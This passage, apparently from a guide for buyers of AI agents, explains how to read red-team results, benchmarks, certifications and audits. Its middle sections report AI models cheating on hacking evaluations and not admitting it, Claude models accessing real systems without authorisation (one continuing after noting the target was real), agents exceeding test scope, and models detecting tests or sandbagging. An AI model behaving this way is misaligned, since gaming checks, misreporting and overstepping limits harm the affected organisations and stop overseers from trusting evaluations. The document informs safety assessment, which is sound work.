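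The result is less informative about auto mode itself, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded in an average of only 0.09% of attempts even without auto mode or any other added safeguard. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist these attacks, but it can't show how much of the resistance comes from auto mode.

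Auto mode failed more often in two other tests from the same announcement. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command, they stopped it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. In a test with Apollo Research, a safety organization, auto mode missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after improvements. Anthropic warns that this 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The three results don't conflict, because each test used different material and defined failure differently, but a sales page that quoted only the zero would still give a poor picture of the evidence.

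Neither upper bound covers kinds of attack that the testers left out. In the formula, p is the average success rate over the set of attacks from which the testers drew their sample. An attack outside that set couldn't be selected, so it could work every time without affecting the result. If one in 20 real attacks falls outside the set and always works, the overall success rate is at least 5% even if every test run is clean, and repeating the same 72 scenarios more times wouldn't reveal this.

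*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument by comparing language models with ordinary software. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2⁵⁰, or more than a quadrillion, possible paths, so nobody can test them all. To predict reliability from the paths they did test, engineers must assume something about how errors are distributed over the rest. The paper concludes that red teaming can't guarantee that a language model will behave well in future. This is a strong argument against claiming a guarantee, but a test can still be useful evidence if its assumptions are reasonable and the vendor states them.

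Some people read more into Anthropic's result. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a Twitter post suggesting that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", meaning the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison would have loved to believe it but had doubts. Later that month an outside researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode, though Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes the samples as small. That report and Anthropic's result can both be accurate, because 720 failed attempts at some attacks do not show that every other attack will fail.

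### Red teams under pressure

The number of weaknesses in a report also depends on how freely the team could look for them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 participants included company employees, outside contractors and university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming.

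Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed launch date. On the fifth day of one exercise, a participant's boss hinted that the attackers should let the defending blue team win. Another participant's team got into the back end of a weather prediction system, and the client's leaders angrily ordered it to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

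Other teams had little room to look for anything unexpected. One tester received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A system could avoid every term on such a list and still give dangerous medical advice. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in the industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender. A company with that aim has little reason to pay for testing beyond the official list.

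Familiarity with the system can also narrow the search for faults. One participant said that attackers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where those colleagues expect them. Another participant's manager told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed them, but that assumption needed testing. The best arrangement for a buyer may be an outside team with inside information and instructions to try both known and new attacks.

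Like the other interview studies, this one can't show how common such pressures are, and all its participants worked in China, which has its own rules on AI content. But van der Maden and colleagues' interviews showed that pressure to launch isn't unique to China. If a red-team report lists only two weaknesses, the agent may be robust, or someone may have cut the exercise short on the fifth day. The buyer should ask when the exercise started and finished, and who could have stopped it.

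### Security theater or a fault worth finding

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies offer red teaming as the answer to every concern about AI, they come close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. All six of the exercises they studied found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half the reports gave specific examples of what the attackers had found. Developers often described their repairs vaguely or not at all, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems had gone away.

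Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release because it has conflicting interests, while an outside team may recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it. Still, the six releases alone are weak evidence that red-teaming is security theater. The developers may have fixed the worst faults before release, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do effective work that they don't publish.

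Defenders of red teaming can reply that an exercise is worthwhile if it finds one serious fault and the company fixes it. If two weeks of attacks reveal that any customer can read any other customer's orders, and the shop fixes this, it has avoided a disaster, even if the report is vague and the success rate meaningless. Feffer and colleagues' own evidence supports this reply. In all six cases, red teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

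Red teaming is worth doing because the shop benefits when faults are repaired, whether or not anyone publishes a report. But a buyer who hears only that the exercise took place has little reason to trust the agent, because they can't tell whether the team found the worst fault or whether the company fixed it. A vendor that uses the exercise to reassure that buyer is engaging in safety theater.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say that companies should track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise". They also object to treating it as a contest to collect as many clever attacks as possible. Ten variations of one trick may matter less than a single finding that an AI agent has unnecessary permission to issue refunds.

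During a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research shared attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo needed the separate set to learn whether the improvement extended to new attacks, and it needed to repeat attacks that auto mode had previously caught to find the new failures.

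### Facts that a red-team summary must state

Feffer and colleagues recommend that a report give at least the resources the exercise used, how well it met goals set in advance, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the system. They also list questions about the version tested, the threat model, the team and its access. Together with the points about rates above, these items make a summary that would fit on one page. The examples below are for the online shop's agent.

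| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| System attacked | Version 3.2 of the agent, with working tools and invented customer records |
| Attackers and who paid them | Four testers from an outside firm, paid by the vendor |
| Time and access | Ten working days, with the agent's instructions and permission to send it emails |
| Harms sought | Leaks of customer data |
| Known gaps | No attacks in languages other than English, and none through attachments |
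| Source of the attacks | 60 scenarios, written for this agent and refined against version 3.2 |
| Rule for success | Another customer's data appears in a reply, an email or a log |
| Who applied the rule | A judge model, with two people checking every flagged run and 100 others |
| Attempts | Ten runs of each scenario |
| Result | Nine of the 60 scenarios worked at least once, and 31 of the 600 runs succeeded |
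| Goal set in advance | No scenario should work more than once in ten runs |
| Repairs | Seven weaknesses closed and two still open, each with a named person responsible |
| Retest | The original 60 scenarios and 20 new ones, all on version 3.3 |
| Other evaluations | The scripted leak test, on version 3.1 |

If no attack succeeds, the summary should also include an upper bound on the success rate and state whether that bound assumes independent runs or independent scenarios. Vendors can provide every fact in this table without publishing the text of any attack. They sometimes have good reason to keep details secret, since a working attack could help criminals.

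## Checking whether the test covered the agent that will run

If a red-team summary names "version 3.2 of the agent, with working tools", a buyer can ask whether customers will use that version with those tools. They often won't, as the vendor may have tested only the language model inside the agent or changed the agent after the test. Even a test of the right system can have flaws that don't show in the score.

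### What an agent adds to its model

The table compares a typical test of a model with the online shop's agent, which uses the same model to deal with customers.

| Part | In the model test | In the shop's agent | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A generic prompt or none | Two pages on refunds, returns and tone | "Always resolve the complaint" leads to refunds nobody is owed |
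| Tools | None | Order look-up, refunds, email | A wrong answer becomes a wrong payment |
| Permissions | None | Can read every order | One mistake can expose any customer |
| Memory | Cleared after each question | Kept between conversations | One customer's details turn up in another's chat |
| Connected data | Only the test question | Supplier emails, reviews, attachments | An email contains a hidden instruction |
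| Human approval | None | Staff approve refunds above $50 | Staff approve refunds without reading them |

A good test result for the model doesn't cover anything in the last column. The approval step may help less than it appears to, since people in Anthropic's auto mode study rarely stopped the dangerous command.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, separates a model's ability to do something from its tendency to do it. A test might establish that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email without establishing how often the shop's agent would write one, or whether the agent's permissions would let it send one. The analysis also points out that a safeguard may never have been tested with the deployed system's permissions and components.

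*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that organizes an agent's work into steps. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

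Individual models' scores changed much more than the average score did. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A buyer therefore can't subtract a standard amount from a model's published score to account for the scaffold.

Much of the 7.3-point fall may reflect the test more than the models. Many questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical questions could raise or lower scores by 5 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark. The fall is therefore weak evidence that map-reduce makes models more dangerous, but good evidence that a bare model's score may not hold once the model is part of an agent. The benchmarks also covered only bias, truthfulness,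 sycophancy and needless refusals, so the experiment can't show what happens when an agent can spend money. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

### Comparing the tested and the deployed system

A buyer can make the comparison in six steps, most of which need no technical skill.

1. Find out exactly what the testers ran. The vendor should give the version of the agent, the version of the model inside it and the dates of the test. A product name isn't enough, because the vendor may keep the name when it changes the model.
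2. List the parts of both systems side by side. The list should cover the model, the six parts in the table above and any safety filters. It should also include the limits on time and computing power, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears.
3. Mark each difference, and ask whether the deployed agent can see, remember or do anything that the tested agent couldn't.
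4. Compare the users and the tasks. The testers may have written short requests in English, while the shop's customers also write in Polish, attach photographs and pursue the same complaint for a week.
5. Look for another test that covers each marked difference. If there isn't one, record that part as untested.
6. Rerun some of the original test on the agent as installed, using invented customer records. If the vendor found four leaks in 500 requests and the buyer finds 15, the two systems probably differ in some way that the list missed.

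Suppose the vendor tested version 3.2 without memory, and the shop will run it with memory switched on. The leak test is still evidence about requests within a single conversation, but not about whether the agent will tell one customer what another said in an earlier conversation. The shop therefore needs a test in which one invented customer supplies a secret and another asks for it in a later conversation.

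### Changes that should void a result

A vendor may change an agent every week, and nobody can repeat a two-week red-team exercise each time. A workable rule is that a change voids a result if it could plausibly have made the result worse. For the shop's leak test, that would include any of these changes:

- The vendor replaces or updates the model.
- The agent gains a tool, a permission or a new source of data.
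- Someone switches on memory or lengthens the time the agent keeps it.
- Someone removes or loosens a filter or an approval step.
- The vendor rewrites the instructions about customer data or changes the scaffold.

Rerunning the scripted test overnight may be enough after small edits to the instructions. If the vendor only removes a tool or a permission, the old result usually still applies.

Updating the model belongs on the list even if the new model is better. When OpenAI tried to talk its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI reported in September 2026 that in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models. A deployer that upgraded because of the refusal rate would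 get a model that was better at refusing harmful requests but, at least in those simulations, more likely to take unauthorized actions on its own.

Results can also go out of date while the agent stays the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. ExploitBench measures ability, but tests of resistance to attack also go out of date, because attackers keep inventing attacks that existing tests don't include. A buyer of an agent that reads messages from strangers could reasonably ask for tests with new attacks every few months and an expiry date on each result.

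### Agents that exploit the test

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. For example, the shop's vendor might test refunds by checking whether each order record ends up marked "identity confirmed, refund paid". An agent that fills in "identity confirmed" without confirming anything will pass. If 90 of 100 runs pass and the agent took this shortcut in 12 of those 90, it did the job properly only 78 times.

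In July 2026, AISI reported how often leading models try such shortcuts in its hacking tests. In each test, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. AISI had another language model read the full record of each run and flag attempts to cheat. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

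The rates count both successful and failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some. AISI hadn't prompted any model to cheat, and it doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. Since these were hacking tasks, 14.1% is a poor estimate of how often the same model would cut corners on refunds.

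Asking the models afterward whether they had tried to cheat was unreliable because they did not consistently admit it. They described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention cheating. In one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's testing systems that it set off a security alert.

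AISI's staff read through the records before publishing a capability result, and to their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published figure. They acknowledge that they can rule out only the cheating they could detect. AISI notes, however, that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization. Engineers naturally look into failures, but a successful shortcut is recorded as a pass, so a buyer should ask who read the records of the runs that passed.

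### Test environments that differ from their description

Also in July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of the test machines it had believed were isolated were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests set in fictional companies. The prompt told the model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

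Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a later search of that many transcripts brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests by the same partner.

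The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed until July. Spot checks probably wouldn't have helped, since someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the fault sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a tool that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

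Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since the models were doing the assigned task under a false description. It adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior, but these tests ran without them. However, Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs even after writing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognized that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into so few cases.

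An accurate description doesn't guarantee that agents will stay within a test's bounds either. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking test from the same month, in which AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI still identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary guidance on securing such test environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed so far.

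Few buyers will commission hacking tests, but ordinary test environments can also differ from real conditions. The shop's vendor may have connected its agent to a dummy payment service that accepts every refund. The agent was then never tested on a payment that fails halfway, and it might respond to one by paying the customer twice. The buyer can ask which parts of the environment were imitations and who checked.

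### Models that can tell a test from real use

Testers assume that an agent will behave the same way after the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, and warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In experiments, models have also performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

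*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) names the difference between a model's behavior on a task it recognizes as a test and its behavior on the same task when the task looks like real use. Suppose the shop's agent shows signs of recognizing 400 of the 500 requests in the leak test as test requests. It leaks data in one of those 400 and in three of the other 100. The overall rate is 0.8%, below the 1% limit, so the agent passes. But real customers' messages will look like the 100, where the rate was 3%. Three leaks are too few for a firm estimate, and the 100 requests may have been harder. A fair comparison would use the same requests with and without obvious signs of a test.

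*The Evaluation Differential* argues that once such a gap is documented, safety claims must be narrower, whatever causes it. In the example, the vendor could claim a low leak rate only for requests that look like tests, which is of little use to a shop.

Removing the signs of a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment in April 2026, the agent worked out the name of the organization and the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more realistic approach. Developers take a representative sample of conversations from a product already in use, have the new model write its own replies, and estimate how often it misbehaves. This avoids most of the cues that give a test away and covers ordinary requests in roughly their real proportions. A shop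 with a year of chat records could do something similar, with customers' details removed. But past conversations won't contain attacks nobody has tried yet, so the shop would still need a red team.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude did in Anthropic's incidents. An agent that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake could therefore do real damage.

### Loose definitions and faulty scoring

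A benchmark can also fail because its makers never settled what it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined what was being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted one. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness".

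A review of articles about benchmarks found that only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and covers all kinds of benchmarks, so recent safety tests may be better.

Agent benchmarks have further problems because they need a working environment and a way to judge what the agent did in it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assesses ten popular benchmarks on two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete the task only when it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity if the scoring marks a run as successful only when the agent succeeded. Seven of the ten had flaws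 in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

τ-bench tests customer service agents much like the shop's, including one for an airline. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should refuse them. But the scoring also counted no response as correct, so a dummy agent that returned nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

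Safety tests are especially prone to this fault because an agent that does nothing usually does no harm. If the shop's order look-up broke down during the leak test, the agent would leak nothing and get a perfect score. To rule this out, the vendor should mix in legitimate requests, such as a customer asking about their own order, and report how many the agent handled correctly. Another quick check is to run the test on a dummy agent that does nothing. If the dummy passes, a pass by the real agent is little evidence that it is safe.

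Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. Some newer papers assess their benchmarks against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through its three parts and states the benchmark's main gap, the lack of human researchers' results for comparison. A buyer judging a benchmark could start by asking the vendor for a similar statement.

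### A result published with its conditions

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) shows how to report a test's conditions. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it has no planted weakness for models to find. AISI reports that both Astra models took over the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The paper also states that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't reflect how they perform with those safeguards on, as in public use.

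*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further conditions from AISI's technical report. These conditions affect what the result means in different ways.

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Members of the public would find it harder to get this performance |
| Automated protection on, but no people or AI responding to the attack | Active defenders might have stopped it |
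| A setup error let the models reach internal services directly | The models could skip an early stage of the attack |
| One Windows security feature off and no updates from September 2026 or later | A fully updated network might be harder to break into |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks are very different, and may be easier or harder to attack |
| A single narrow goal | The result doesn't cover everything an attacker might want to do |
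| No human help | A skilled person guiding the model might do better |

AISI adds that better scaffolds and bigger budgets might also improve the models' performance. Some of the test conditions therefore make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others make them look less dangerous.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) both use a time from a single run in their headlines. Constantin's article reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and describes the missing safeguards and the setup error, but neither headline mentions these facts. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that anyone with a subscription could break into a well-defended company in an afternoon.

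A headline could mislead just as badly by understating the models' abilities. "AI beats hacking test after setup error, with no defenders" would be accurate, but it would encourage readers to dismiss a serious result, because the network was hardened and the models did original security research of a kind AISI hadn't seen in its earlier tests. "OpenAI model fails UK's hardest hacking test" would be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but badly out of date as a guide to what OpenAI's models can do.

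AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, without safeguards, to find out what the model could do to a network. Even with a full account of the test conditions, a shop that builds its agent on the released version would learn almost nothing from this test about whether the agent will reveal one customer's address to another.

### The case for testing before release

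Despite all these failures, tests before release are worth the trouble, because without them a company would find out about its agent's faults from the people the agent had harmed. Test results have also changed what developers release. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

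More recently, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its risk framework, because early test results were so strong. It then strengthened the model's safeguards. The tests had many of the limits described above, but they still justified extra caution. Finding a dangerous ability in an artificial setting is a good reason to add safeguards, even if nobody knows how often the ability would matter in practice, but failing to find one is a much weaker reason to leave them out.

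Some faults appear only in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. The adjusted models had benchmark scores similar to the originals' but made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often. In another study, models with strong benchmark scores gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

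Staged release helps catch such faults while they can do only limited damage. The shop might let its agent answer questions for a month, then pay refunds of up to $20, then pay larger ones. The first stage also involves far more conversations than a test, so it is more likely to include a rare leak. The shop needs someone to check the records so that it notices the leak.

Each stage shows only how the agent behaves with the permissions it has at the time. A month of answering questions without trouble is little evidence that it will handle refunds well. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to emerge. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, but planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. That is enough time to find common faults, but probably not rare ones or those that people are slow to report.

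Incident reports provide information that no test can, because they describe harm that has happened. But they usually don't include the number of uses that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, and they leave out harm that nobody detects. By the time of its disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had noticed. A low number of reported incidents may therefore mean that an agent is safe or that nobody is looking for harm.

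A company can turn each incident into a test. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by checking that new models resist the ones found in earlier testing. The shop could write a test for every leak, wrong refund and successful trick, and run all the tests before each update.

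## Reading a certificate or an outside audit

Few buyers can rerun a vendor's tests or read thousands of logged runs, so many rely on outside auditors. Suppose the online shop bought its agent from a company whose website displays the badges "ISO 42001 certified", "SOC 2" and "AIUC-1 certified". The auditors behind these badges examined different things, and two of the three may never have sent the agent a message.

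### Four things an outsider can attest

| What the outsider attests | Example | What the outsider examines | What the shop still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a process for managing AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits | Whether the agent leaks data |
| The company's controls worked over a period | SOC 2 (Type 2) | Samples of records, such as who could open customer files | Whether a hidden instruction can misuse access that the agent is supposed to have |
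| A product passed specified tests | AIUC-1 | The agent's behavior under attack, plus policies and technical controls | Whether it resists attacks outside the tests |
| A developer's safety claims are true | Frontier AI auditing | Non-public information about models, hardware and decisions | Whether an agent that someone else built on the developer's model is safe |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organization governs its use of AI. Certification has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the documents and the design of the system, then check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. LRQA, which performs such audits, says in its *ISO 42001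 Client Information Note* that the second stage checks whether staff follow the policies and whether the organization has carried out at least one internal audit and one management review.

An auditor can confirm all this without running the agent. A vendor could in principle measure a leak rate of 5%, record it, have the responsible manager accept the risk and still hold the certificate. The process is useful because somebody has to measure the risk and take responsibility for the decision. A buyer can ask for the certificate's scope, which may cover only one department, and for the "statement of applicability", where the vendor lists which of the standard's controls it has adopted and justifies any omissions.

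SOC 2 is a report by a certified public accountant on how a service company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The accountant might pick 25 former employees and check that the vendor canceled each one's access on time. If it did so all 25 times, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, by the formula used for red-team attempts that all fail.

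The Journal of Accountancy (2026) stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The accountant gives an opinion, which may contain reservations, and a Type 2 report lists the checks that failed, called exceptions. A buyer who sees only the badge doesn't see the reservations or the exceptions. The list of exceptions may be the most useful page for the shop.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 comes closest to a safety test of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

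AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, shows how some of these controls would apply to an agent that might pay an unauthorized refund. The vendor must show that the agent can use only approved tools (control D003.1), has transaction limits (D003.2) and keeps a record of each tool call (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is a supplement. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job (D004.1). The result of this test matters most to the shop, because a limit that looks sound in a settings file may fail when a customer argues with the agent for an hour.

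In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) describes the process from inside Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. The vendor and the assessors first agree which agent to assess. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, helps fill them, and then attacks the agent. An audit of the evidence follows. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

Several organizations share the work. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the firm's role as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The vendor chooses the auditor and pays for the certification. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI, reports that the certification has no list price.

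The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. This is an advantage over a yearly audit because vendors change their agents often. But Mindgard found no public procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer should ask for the latest test result as well as the certificate.

The number of tests also needs checking. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* refers to more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. Mindgard explains that this figure includes many variations of the same kinds of attack. AIUC may run far fewer simulations on a particular agent.

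In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security specialist Lenny Zeltser treats the certificate as useful evidence but notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data to include. If the shop's vendor certified a version that only answers questions, the certificate wouldn't cover the version that pays refunds. AIUC agrees in its submission that assessing the underlying model isn't enough.

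Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society areas. Mindgard disagrees about safety, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests for harmful outputs at least every three months among the requirements. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking the vendor which controls were tested on the agent and which an auditor checked only on paper.

### An accounting firm's certified agent

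In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's staff by voice to record their expertise. For AIUC's certification, the agent went through more than 900 tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or obey hidden instructions.

CFO Dive reports that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may still have found minor ones, and what counts as "major" depends on who set the scale. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in its US operations, told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigor but didn't remove the risks.

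According to the announcement, KPMG was also joining the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1, and an AIUC co-founder welcomed the prospect of "a broader assurance relationship". Nothing in the announcement suggests that this business relationship affected the tests, but AIUC had a commercial reason to want KPMG to pass.

### The partnership with the accountants

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

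The combination makes sense for the shop because the accountant can check whether the vendor's staff have too much access to customer records, and AIUC can test whether an outsider can trick the agent into revealing them. The accountants also have to follow the AICPA's code of conduct and have other accountants review their work. But "comprehensive" is too strong, because neither part shows how the agent will behave with the shop's own permissions and data unless the assessors include them in the scope.

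AIUC is relying on the reputation of SOC 2, which has problems of its own. According to the Journal of Accountancy, technology companies that promise "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports have damaged the reports' credibility. The AICPA, which publishes SOC 2, is trying to protect that credibility. It planned to expand its oversight of SOC 2 peer reviews from June 2026, according to CertPro, which sells compliance services. In October it also opened a consultation on changes to the criteria, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

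### Auditing the companies that train the models

Some safety claims are about what a developer does, and no test of a product can settle them. For example, a developer may claim that thieves couldn't copy its models, or that it monitors the models only its staff can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify such claims using secure access to non-public information. The paper defines "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

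The paper grades audits by how much confidence they can justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
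| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out the possibility that the company deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It may include the model's internals, its training details, records of the company's computing use and management decisions, and interviews with staff. The company's secrets need protection at every level. The paper suggests, for instance, showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises.

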